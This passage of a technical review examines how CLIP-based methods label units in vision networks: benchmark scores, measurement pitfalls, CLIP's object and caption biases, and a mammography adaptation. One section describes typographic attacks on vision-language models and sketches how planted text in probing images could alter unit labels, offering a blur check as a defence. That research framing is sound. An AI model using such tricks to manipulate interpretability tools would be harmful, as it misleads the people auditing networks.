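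Suppose a unit's concept appears in a share f of the control images, and the unit responds to these just as it responds to generated images of the concept. A generated image then beats all the controls without the concept and, on average, half of those with it. The highest AUC a correct label can get is

1 − f + f/2 = 1 − f/2

An ImageNet class makes up about 0.1% of the images, so a perfect label for it can reach an AUC of almost 1. If blue areas appear in 40% of the photographs, a perfect label for a unit that responds to blue can't score more than about 0.80. An AUC of 0.80 can therefore come from a perfect label for a common colour or a mediocre label for a rare object.

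### LINE's results on the same test

*LINE* repeated the generated-image test in 2026 with 100 units per network and added *Describe-and-Dissect* to the comparison. CLIP-Dissect's labels came from its usual 20,000 words. The table gives the average AUC.

| Network | Training data | LINE | CLIP-Dissect | INVERT | Describe-and-Dissect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | ImageNet | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
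| ResNet-18 | Places365 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| ResNet-50 | Places365 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 0.94 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| DINOv3 | LVD-1689M | 0.94 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.62 |

CLIP-Dissect scores between 0.87 and 0.90 on the four ResNets and much lower on the two vision transformers. However, Kopf and colleagues measured 0.95 for it on DINO, an earlier self-supervised transformer, so it doesn't fail on all transformers. *Describe-and-Dissect*'s scores on the transformers are unreliable because its code has a bug in how it crops images for them.

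LINE's lead is large, but LINE optimises almost exactly what the test measures. For a given unit, the control mean and standard deviation are fixed, so the label whose generated images have the highest mean activation also has the highest MAD. LINE's search maximises that mean on five images from Stable Diffusion XL, and the test uses 50 images from the same generator.

LINE's search and the test both used Stable Diffusion XL, so the researchers checked whether this explained LINE's lead by switching the search to FLUX.1, a different image model. LINE's average AUC fell from 0.95 to 0.93 and its MAD from 3.71 to 3.41, still well above CLIP-Dissect's 0.84 and 2.74, so its labels don't depend on the quirks of one generator. The search still maximises the quantity that the test measures, so a high score is weaker evidence for LINE than for CLIP-Dissect. On one network, the ResNet-18 trained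 on Places365, LINE's lead over CLIP-Dissect in MAD wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.15).

### What a high AUC can miss

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) proposed sanity checks for the measures used to test labels. According to *LINE*, neither AUC nor MAD passes all the checks.

The test measures whether the label's concept activates the unit but not what else does, because all the generated images show that concept. Suppose a unit responds equally to all dogs, which make up 118 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Generated komondors activate it as strongly as generated dogs of mixed breeds, so the labels "komondor" and "dog" both get an AUC of about 0.94 and the same MAD. But "komondor" would mislead users, because it suggests that the unit ignores other dogs.

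A search that maximises activation makes overly specific labels more likely, since some breed will always activate a dog unit slightly more than the average dog does. *LINE* acknowledges that its test may favour specific concepts. This bias could also explain why joining a unit's three best concepts with "and" improved LINE's predictions on real photographs.

### Predicting activations on real photographs

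Oikarinen and Weng proposed a test on real photographs that correlates a unit's activations with SigLIP's scores for the label. The label "komondor" would get a low correlation for a unit that responds to all dogs, because SigLIP would give low scores to thousands of the dog photos that activate it. But the test depends on SigLIP recognising the concept, and SigLIP misses some of the same concepts as CLIP.

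LINE's table gives these correlations in units of 10⁻¹, so a printed 0.24 means 0.024. Its entry for the ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet is 0.81, with a standard deviation of 0.57 across units. If these were ordinary correlations, which lie between −1 and 1, nearly every unit would need a correlation of almost exactly 1 or −1, which is implausible. The table below gives the converted values.

| Network | Training data | LINE | CLIP-Dissect | INVERT | Describe-and-Dissect |
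|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | ImageNet | 0.057 | 0.041 | 0.047 | 0.044 |
| ResNet-18 | Places365 | 0.051 | 0.029 | 0.020 | 0.064 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 0.081 | 0.033 | 0.048 | 0.066 |
| ResNet-50 | Places365 | 0.036 | 0.024 | 0.016 | 0.057 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 0.026 | 0.007 | 0.023 | 0.008 |
| DINOv3 | LVD-1689M | 0.032 | 0.009 | 0.024 | 0.011 |

All the correlations are tiny. Even 0.081 means that the label accounts for less than 1% of the variation in the unit's activations.

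The ranking also differs between AUC and correlation. *Describe-and-Dissect* has the lowest average AUC on the four ResNets, but its average correlation on them is 0.058, slightly ahead of LINE's 0.056 and well ahead of CLIP-Dissect's 0.032. *LINE* attributes *Describe-and-Dissect*'s low AUC to its use of image crops and questions whether cropping is a sound way to label units at all. The correlations don't support that doubt, since a method that relies on crops was the best on both networks trained on scenes. A more likely reason is that *Describe-and-Dissect* writes broader descriptions, which score lower on a test of peak activation but higher on one that covers every image.

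### Scores for the projection method

*Contrastive Semantic Projection* used both kinds of test. The table gives averages over its two ResNets and two sparse autoencoders. Every method chose from the same candidate labels, the class names of ImageNet-21k. The mean activation is a percentage of the unit's highest activation on the probing images.

| Method | Mean activation on generated images | AUC | Correlation |
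|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-Dissect | 38.5% | 0.84 | 0.237 |
| SemanticLens | 35.7% | 0.81 | 0.233 |
| Linear Explanations | 37.1% | 0.87 | 0.276 |
| Projection, γ = 0.5 | 39.5% | 0.85 | 0.244 |
| Projection, γ = 1 | 40.9% | 0.87 | 0.242 |

Full projection leads CLIP-Dissect by 2.4 points on mean activation. The difference is small but unlikely to be due to chance, since a test comparing the methods unit by unit gave p ≈ 0.00003. The setup also favoured CLIP-Dissect, which used the top 30 images for each unit. With its usual 100 images, it scored 1.5 points lower on the ResNet-50 and 2.3 points lower on one of the autoencoders.

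Linear Explanations has the best correlation. Again, the best-scoring method is the one whose objective is closest to the test, since its regression and the correlation both cover the unit's whole range of activations, as the researchers also point out. They add that none of their three measures tests whether people find the labels useful.

### The same method in three benchmarks

CLIP-Dissect's scores for the last hidden layer of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet appear in all three projects, and they differ a lot.

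| Benchmark | Candidate words | Units | AUC | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kopf and colleagues | 20,000 common words plus ImageNet class names | 50, random | 0.95 | – |
| *LINE* | 20,000 common words | 100 | 0.87 | 0.033 |
| *Contrastive Semantic Projection* | ImageNet-21k class names | 200 with the highest mean activation | 0.83 | 0.208 |

The AUC varies by 0.12 between benchmarks, which is more than the gap between LINE and CLIP-Dissect on most of the ResNets. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* uses 500 MS COCO photographs of everyday scenes as control images, while the other two use ImageNet's validation set. Units with a high mean activation also tend to respond to many images, which lowers the highest AUC they can reach.

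The correlation for the same method and layer is about six times as high in one project as in the other. The choice of units may explain part of this, since units that are active on more images are probably easier to predict. The two projects may also have converted SigLIP's similarities into scores differently. Whatever the cause, a score from one project can't serve as a baseline for a method tested in another.

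### Removing the concept from the image

A label can name something that appears alongside the unit's concept instead of the concept itself, as when a unit that responds to cartons is labelled "cat". Another way to catch this error is to edit the labelled object out of the photographs that activate the unit. If the activation stays high, the label is wrong.

*LINE* tested labels for units of a ResNet-50 trained on Places365 by instructing an image-editing model to remove the labelled concept from photographs. Removing a volcano for one unit and a steam train for another cut the activations to almost zero. These are selected examples from units that respond strongly to their labels, and the paper gives no average over all units. The editing model sometimes left the object in place or changed other parts of the scene. Some edited images also had a different resolution from the originals, which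 can lower the activation by itself, so a person still has to check each edited image.

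## Which of CLIP's own biases pass into the labels?

CLIP can cause a wrong label even when the word list, the probing images and the similarity function are all good. Many of its errors don't reach the labels, because SoftWPMI adds up evidence from 100 images and compares it with the rest of the layer. This mostly removes an error on a few images, or the same error on all images. The errors that affect a unit's label are the ones CLIP makes repeatedly on that unit's images and less often on other units' images.

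### What captions mention

CLIP tends to favour objects over properties such as colour and texture. *Parts of Speech–Grounded Subspaces in Vision-Language Models* (Oldfield, Tzelepis et al., 2023) shows a photograph whose CLIP embedding is dominated by the word "goldfish", although several other words describe the picture accurately.

*Two Effects, One Trigger* (Schrodi, Hoffmann et al., 2024) traces this preference for objects to CLIP's training captions, which usually name the most noticeable thing in a picture and leave out the rest. The image encoder has no access to the caption, so it does best by encoding what captions usually mention. To test this, the researchers trained small models on pictures of digits that varied in colour, size and thickness. Every caption named the digit, and the researchers changed only how many of the other properties it mentioned. They found that the preference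 for objects arose because the captions contained less information than the images.

This suggests that CLIP favours whatever captions mention, including settings and activities. It fits CLIP-Dissect's errors on units that respond to blue, since "underwater" is a setting and "snorkeling" is an activity. Oikarinen and Weng say that CLIP-Dissect missed the white-background unit because the method isn't good at focusing on the background, but *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek, 2025) cites earlier work which found that CLIP tends to focus on backgrounds. Captions may explain this apparent conflict, since they are more likely to mention the sea behind a swimmer than a blank backdrop.

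CLIP represents blank backdrops. *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2023) matched descriptions to CLIP's attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between image positions. For a head that specialises in colour, one of the top five descriptions was "Minimalist white backdrop". This information probably has little effect on the score of a whole image, which depends mostly on the main subject. The word list may also have contributed to CLIP-Dissect's miss, because it contains only single words and so has no entry for "white background".

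The preference is far from absolute. Oikarinen and Weng show about fifteen of the most interpretable units in an early layer of a ResNet-50. CLIP-Dissect labelled at least eight of them with a plain colour word, such as "green", "purple" or "red", and four others with "snorkeling". CLIP can evidently name a colour when the unit's images have little else in common. The errors seem to arise when most of the images also share something that captions would mention.

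Choosing a CLIP model with a weaker preference for objects may not help much, because Schrodi and colleagues found that such models aren't necessarily better at recognising attributes. Oldfield and colleagues offer a different remedy, which is to separate the parts of CLIP's space that correspond to nouns and adjectives. Let X_i hold the CLIP embeddings of all words of type i, such as adjectives. Their method looks for a set of directions W, all at right angles to one another, that maximises

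‖WᵀX_i‖² − Σ_j ‖WᵀX_j‖²

The sum runs over the other word types, which gives a subspace where adjectives vary a lot and nouns, verbs and adverbs vary little. Classifying images in such subspaces improved the accuracy of one CLIP model on 14 of 15 datasets. For a unit in an early layer, scoring words in the adjective subspace might stop "underwater" from scoring higher than "blue". Oldfield and colleagues tested the subspaces on classification and image generation, but not on labelling units.

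### Reading the words in a picture

CLIP also reads text in images. Goh and colleagues found that CLIP classifies an object with a handwritten label stuck on it as whatever is written on the label. *SCAM* (2025) tests this weakness with 1,162 photographs of 660 kinds of object, with sticky notes bearing 206 different words. According to *Not What You Asked For* (2026), which studies the same attack on household robots, the notes reduced accuracy by 26% on average across 99 vision-language models.

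CLIP's sensitivity to written text affects a unit's label only if many of the unit's top images contain the same or related text. Suppose a network that can't recognise text has a unit that responds to the shape of bottles, and most bottles in the probing images are from one brand. CLIP recognises the brand name, which raises the scores of words associated with it. If every bottle had a different name on it, no single word's score would rise on all the images. That may be why CLIP-Dissect could correctly label a unit that responds to printed text in general.

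Someone who supplies the probing images could deliberately change a unit's label by writing a word on the images that activate it. This might alter CLIP's scores while leaving the unit's activations almost unchanged, whereas the attacks by Srivastava and colleagues changed the activations. *SCAM* found that text added digitally works much like real handwriting, so the attacker would only have to edit the image files. There seems to be no published test of this attack on unit labels. A simple check would be to blur all the text in a unit's top images and label the unit again.

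### Words with a head start

Some words have fairly high CLIP scores for most images, so a raw score of 0.25 can be high for one word and ordinary for another. SoftWPMI's correction for the rest of the layer is meant to remove this advantage, but removes only part of it when the word list is long.

If a word scores 0.04 higher than its rivals on every image, CLIP-Dissect's softmax, with a = 10, multiplies that word's probability by e^0.4, or about 1.5. This factor doesn't cancel in SoftWPMI. With 20,000 words the probabilities are tiny, so each of SoftWPMI's terms is roughly a constant plus a weighted sum of probabilities, and the factor multiplies the difference between the two terms. If the probabilities were large, the factor would appear in both terms and cancel.

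The table shows an invented example with 20,000 candidate words, most of which score 0.18 on every image. The other units in the layer respond to ordinary images, on which each word has its usual score. The third column of numbers gives the first term minus its value for a word with zero probability.

| Word | Usual CLIP score | Score on this unit's images | First term | SoftWPMI score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
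| "gravel" | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.80 | 0.31 |
| "beach" | 0.22 | 0.27 | 1.19 | 0.46 |
| "photograph" | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.88 | 0.00 |

The correction works well for "photograph", which would beat "gravel" on the first term alone but drops to zero because it fits this unit no better than any other. It works less well for "beach". The scores of "gravel" and "beach" both rise by 0.05 on the unit's images, so the evidence for them is equally strong, yet "beach" wins by a wide margin because its score was higher to begin with.

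Hard WPMI, with λ = 0.6, leaves 40% of the head start that CLIP gives some words. The cubed cosine removes it completely, because it rescales each word's scores to the same mean and spread. SemanticLens subtracts the same amount from every candidate's score, so it leaves the head start unchanged. Oikarinen and Weng report no test of SoftWPMI without its correction, so the evidence that the correction helps in practice is indirect.

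CLIP's image and text embeddings also lie in separate regions of its space. Schrodi and colleagues found that two of the embedding's dimensions were enough to tell images from texts perfectly. This separation alone does little harm to a label. If all text embeddings are shifted in the same direction, every word's score for a given image changes by about the same amount, which has little effect on the softmax output.

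A more troubling result is that two class names can be close in CLIP's text space without their pictures being close in its image space. Schrodi and colleagues ranked the classes of several datasets by their closeness to each class, once with image embeddings and once with text embeddings. They measured the disagreement between the two rankings on a scale where 0 means the same order, 1 means the reverse order, and unrelated orders average 0.5. CLIP scored 0.34 on CIFAR-10, but about 0.50 on CIFAR-100 and three subsets of ImageNet.

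### Social and cultural associations

CLIP learned from captions people wrote on the web, so it also learned those people's associations. Schrodi and colleagues cite several studies of social biases in such models. *Sparse CLIP* gives a cultural example from a modified CLIP. One feature, which the researchers call "British", responds to pictures of currency, buildings and food, while the words that activate it most are mainly city names.

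Small associations in CLIP could be enough to change a label. Suppose a unit in another network responds to white coats, and most of its top images happen to show women. If CLIP scores "nurse" 0.02 higher than "doctor" on those images, "nurse" gets about 22% more probability than "doctor" on each one, and becomes the label if the two words are otherwise equal. A user might then conclude that the network has learned a gender stereotype, although it came from CLIP.

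No published study seems to have traced a biased label to CLIP. Zaigrajew and colleagues come close by using named sparse-autoencoder features to analyse gender bias in classifiers of celebrity faces. But those classifiers are built on CLIP's embeddings, so CLIP's associations are part of the model under study. For a network unrelated to CLIP, a direct test would be to edit the photographs used to label a unit so that only the person's apparent gender changes. If the unit's activations stay the same and the label changes, the association comes from CLIP.

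### Replacing CLIP with a mammography model

CLIP was trained on few medical images, and Oikarinen and Weng warn that CLIP-Dissect may not work without changes on highly specialised tasks. In *Mammo-CLIP Dissect* (2025), Salahuddin, Dorszewski and colleagues replaced CLIP with Mammo-CLIP, an existing model of the same type trained on breast X-rays and radiology reports. They kept SoftWPMI as the similarity function and worked with two radiologists on a new list of 763 concepts, of which 369 concerned mammography and 394 were everyday words for things such as materials and colours.

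The paper mainly labels units in Mammo-CLIP's own image encoder, using about 4,000 mammograms as probing images. It counts a concept as learned if its similarity to a unit reaches the layer's average. By that standard, the encoder learned 298 concepts and missed 465. The paper's figures imply that the encoder learned 240 of the 369 mammography concepts (65%) and 58 of the 394 everyday ones (15%). Many of the missed medical concepts were reasonable to miss. Of the 54 left after removing near-duplicates, 24 belong to ultrasound or MRI scans rather than mammograms.

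Salahuddin and colleagues compared this with a general version of the model, whose labels included "Shih-Tzu" and "goblet". They conclude that training on mammograms teaches a network more clinical concepts. That is plausible, but each version labelled its own units, so the comparison changes both the network and the labeller. The general version also seems poorly suited to labelling any image. According to the paper, its image encoder was trained on ImageNet and its text encoder on biomedical text, and only the mammography version was then trained on matched images and reports. If so, the general version was never trained to match words with pictures.

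A further experiment used ordinary CLIP to label both image encoders, with 5,000 ImageNet photographs as probing images. The labels shifted towards everyday concepts, which Salahuddin and colleagues attribute to replacing the specialised model, although they had also replaced the mammograms with photographs. The encoder trained on ImageNet received labels for more mammography concepts than the encoder trained on mammograms. It is hard to believe that it had learned more of them, and the result shows that such counts can reflect the labelling model and the probing images more than the network.

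CLIP-type models also often treat a phrase almost as an unordered collection of words. Schrodi and colleagues cite Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2022) on this failure, which can affect labels that are phrases but not one-word labels. For one unit that responds to calcifications (small calcium deposits), all of the top five labels contained "calcification", but a radiologist could confirm only three of them in the images. "Secretory calcification" wasn't there, and nobody can judge "stable calcification" from a single X-ray, because it means that the deposit hasn't changed over time. Salahuddin and colleagues suspect that the model responds to the keyword and ignores the rest of the phrase.

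A unit for breast implants had the same problem. Four of its top five labels mentioned implants, but one was "peri-implant fluid", which mammograms can't show. The evidence that this unit responds to implants is also weaker than it looks. Four of its top five images showed implants, but so did half of the 84 images in the probing set. Five images drawn at random would include at least four with implants about 18% of the time, and the unit was one of many in the layer. With only 84 images, SoftWPMI also had to use all of them for every unit.

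Labelling errors matter most when getting part of a phrase wrong has clinical consequences. After Salahuddin and colleagues trained the encoder further to find suspicious calcifications, its last layer matched seven labels for the shapes of calcifications instead of four, mostly for harmless types. It no longer matched "amorphous calcification", which can be a sign of cancer. The encoder may have lost something important, but if the labelling model scores all these phrases mainly by their shared keyword, the differences between them are unreliable.

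### Labelling CLIP with CLIP

Researchers also use CLIP to label its own units. *From Colors to Classes* ran CLIP-Dissect on CLIP as one of several vision transformers. CLIP's units may match CLIP's scores better simply because both come from the same network, which makes it harder to compare CLIP with the other models.

Whether it is circular to label CLIP's own heads with CLIP depends on what the label is supposed to show. Gandelsman and colleagues studied the last four attention layers of CLIP's image encoder, which account for most of its output. Each head's output is a vector in CLIP's joint image-text space, and the image embedding is approximately the sum of these vectors. The dot product of a head's vector with a text embedding is therefore the head's direct contribution to the image's score for that text, before scaling. A label based on this product can be correct even if CLIP is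 wrong about the world. If CLIP confuses blue with underwater scenes, the label "underwater" on a head that responds to blue still correctly describes what the head adds to CLIP's scores.

To label a head, Gandelsman and colleagues ran many images through CLIP and collected the head's outputs. They chose the description along which the outputs varied most, removed that description's direction from the outputs and the other descriptions, and repeated the search. They found heads that specialise in shapes, colours, counting, places and letters of the alphabet. The letters head fits the finding that CLIP reads text in images.

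They also tested the labels in a way that doesn't depend on CLIP's text encoder agreeing with itself. In the Waterbirds dataset, the background is a misleading clue to the type of bird. Removing the heads whose labels tied them to this clue raised accuracy on the worst-performing group of images from 48% to 73%, which probably would not have happened if the labels had been meaningless.

Other methods name a feature by the word that lies closest to its direction or activates it most. This works only if the feature responds to the same concept in images and in text. According to *Sparse CLIP*, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2025) found that most features of sparse autoencoders trained on CLIP respond to only one of the two. *Sparse CLIP* avoids this by building sparsity into CLIP's own training, and most of its features respond to both. Zaigrajew and colleagues, who train an autoencoder on an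 existing CLIP, verified just over 120 concepts. Their autoencoders have at least 4,096 features, so the verified concepts equal at most about 3% of the number of features. The limits of their vocabulary may partly explain this low share.

*Sparse CLIP* also uses CLIP to measure how interpretable its features are. It scores their clarity, which is how alike each feature's images are in the embeddings of OpenAI's original CLIP. On ImageNet its sparser model scores 0.559, compared with about 0.52 for two sets of sparse-autoencoder features and 0.485 for the dataset as a whole. A feature that groups images as CLIP does will score well even if a person would see little in common between them. Since the paper's models were trained on the same kind of task as the original CLIP, the score may favour them.

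### Judges from the same family

Researchers often compare labelling methods with measures that use CLIP or a close relative. On output units, CLIP-Dissect scores higher than Network Dissection and MILAN whether the measure uses CLIP's text encoder or mpnet, which is unrelated to CLIP. MILAN scores higher than Network Dissection with CLIP's text encoder (0.708 against 0.693) but lower with mpnet.

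Later benchmarks use SigLIP to decide whether a label fits a photograph. SigLIP was trained with a different objective from CLIP, but also on web images and their captions. Schrodi and colleagues include it among their 98 models, and it has the same mismatch between image and text neighbours as CLIP. If a unit responds to blank backgrounds, SigLIP could give the correct label a low score because it doesn't recognise the concept, and a higher score to a wrong label naming an object often photographed on a white background.

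Generated images aren't fully independent of CLIP either, because Stable Diffusion, which several of these tests use, interprets its prompts with CLIP. Oldfield and colleagues show, for example, that when a prompt includes an artist's name, such generators produce both pictures in the artist's style and portraits of the artist, because CLIP's embedding of the name mixes the two.

The unit's response to these images is independent of CLIP, which makes this a better test than using SigLIP. But it is unlikely to catch errors caused by CLIP's preference for objects. Generated zebras have stripes and generated underwater scenes are blue, so the labels "zebra" and "underwater" would pass for units that respond to stripes and blue. Testing each label's simplest alternative as well would catch the error, for example by generating images of striped shirts and striped wallpaper for the unit labelled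 "zebra".

### Do better encoders give better labels?

Oikarinen and Weng expect CLIP-Dissect to improve as CLIP-type models improve, because a user can swap in a better model without changing the algorithm, whereas Network Dissection and MILAN need new annotations to improve. Their argument is sound for recognition, since a model that can't recognise a tumour can't produce the label "tumour", and Mammo-CLIP at least has the relevant vocabulary.

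The mammography experiments don't test the claim cleanly, because Salahuddin and colleagues changed the probing images at the same time as they swapped one CLIP-type model for another.

A better model might give worse labels at first, because CLIP-Dissect's settings may not carry over. Oikarinen and Weng chose a = 10 for the original CLIP's scores. If another model's scores for good and bad words are only half as far apart, a = 10 has the same effect on them as a = 5 has on CLIP's scores, and the probabilities become flatter. A fair comparison would require tuning a separately for each model.

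Some of CLIP's biases may also persist in larger models. *Not What You Asked For* reports that models of all sizes are vulnerable to written words in images. Schrodi and colleagues attribute the preference for objects to captions that leave out most of the picture, so a larger model trained on the same captions should have the same preference. They suggest filtering the training data or writing fuller captions.

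No published experiment seems to have changed only the CLIP model, keeping the network, images and words the same, and counted how many labels change. The experiment would take little compute, since each extra model has to embed only 50,000 images and 20,000 words. The result would need a baseline, because redrawing the probing images already gave a ResNet-50 unit a different label in about a third of the runs by Yan and colleagues. If two CLIP models disagree on about a third of the labels, the disagreement may be no larger than the instability that CLIP-Dissect already has with one model.
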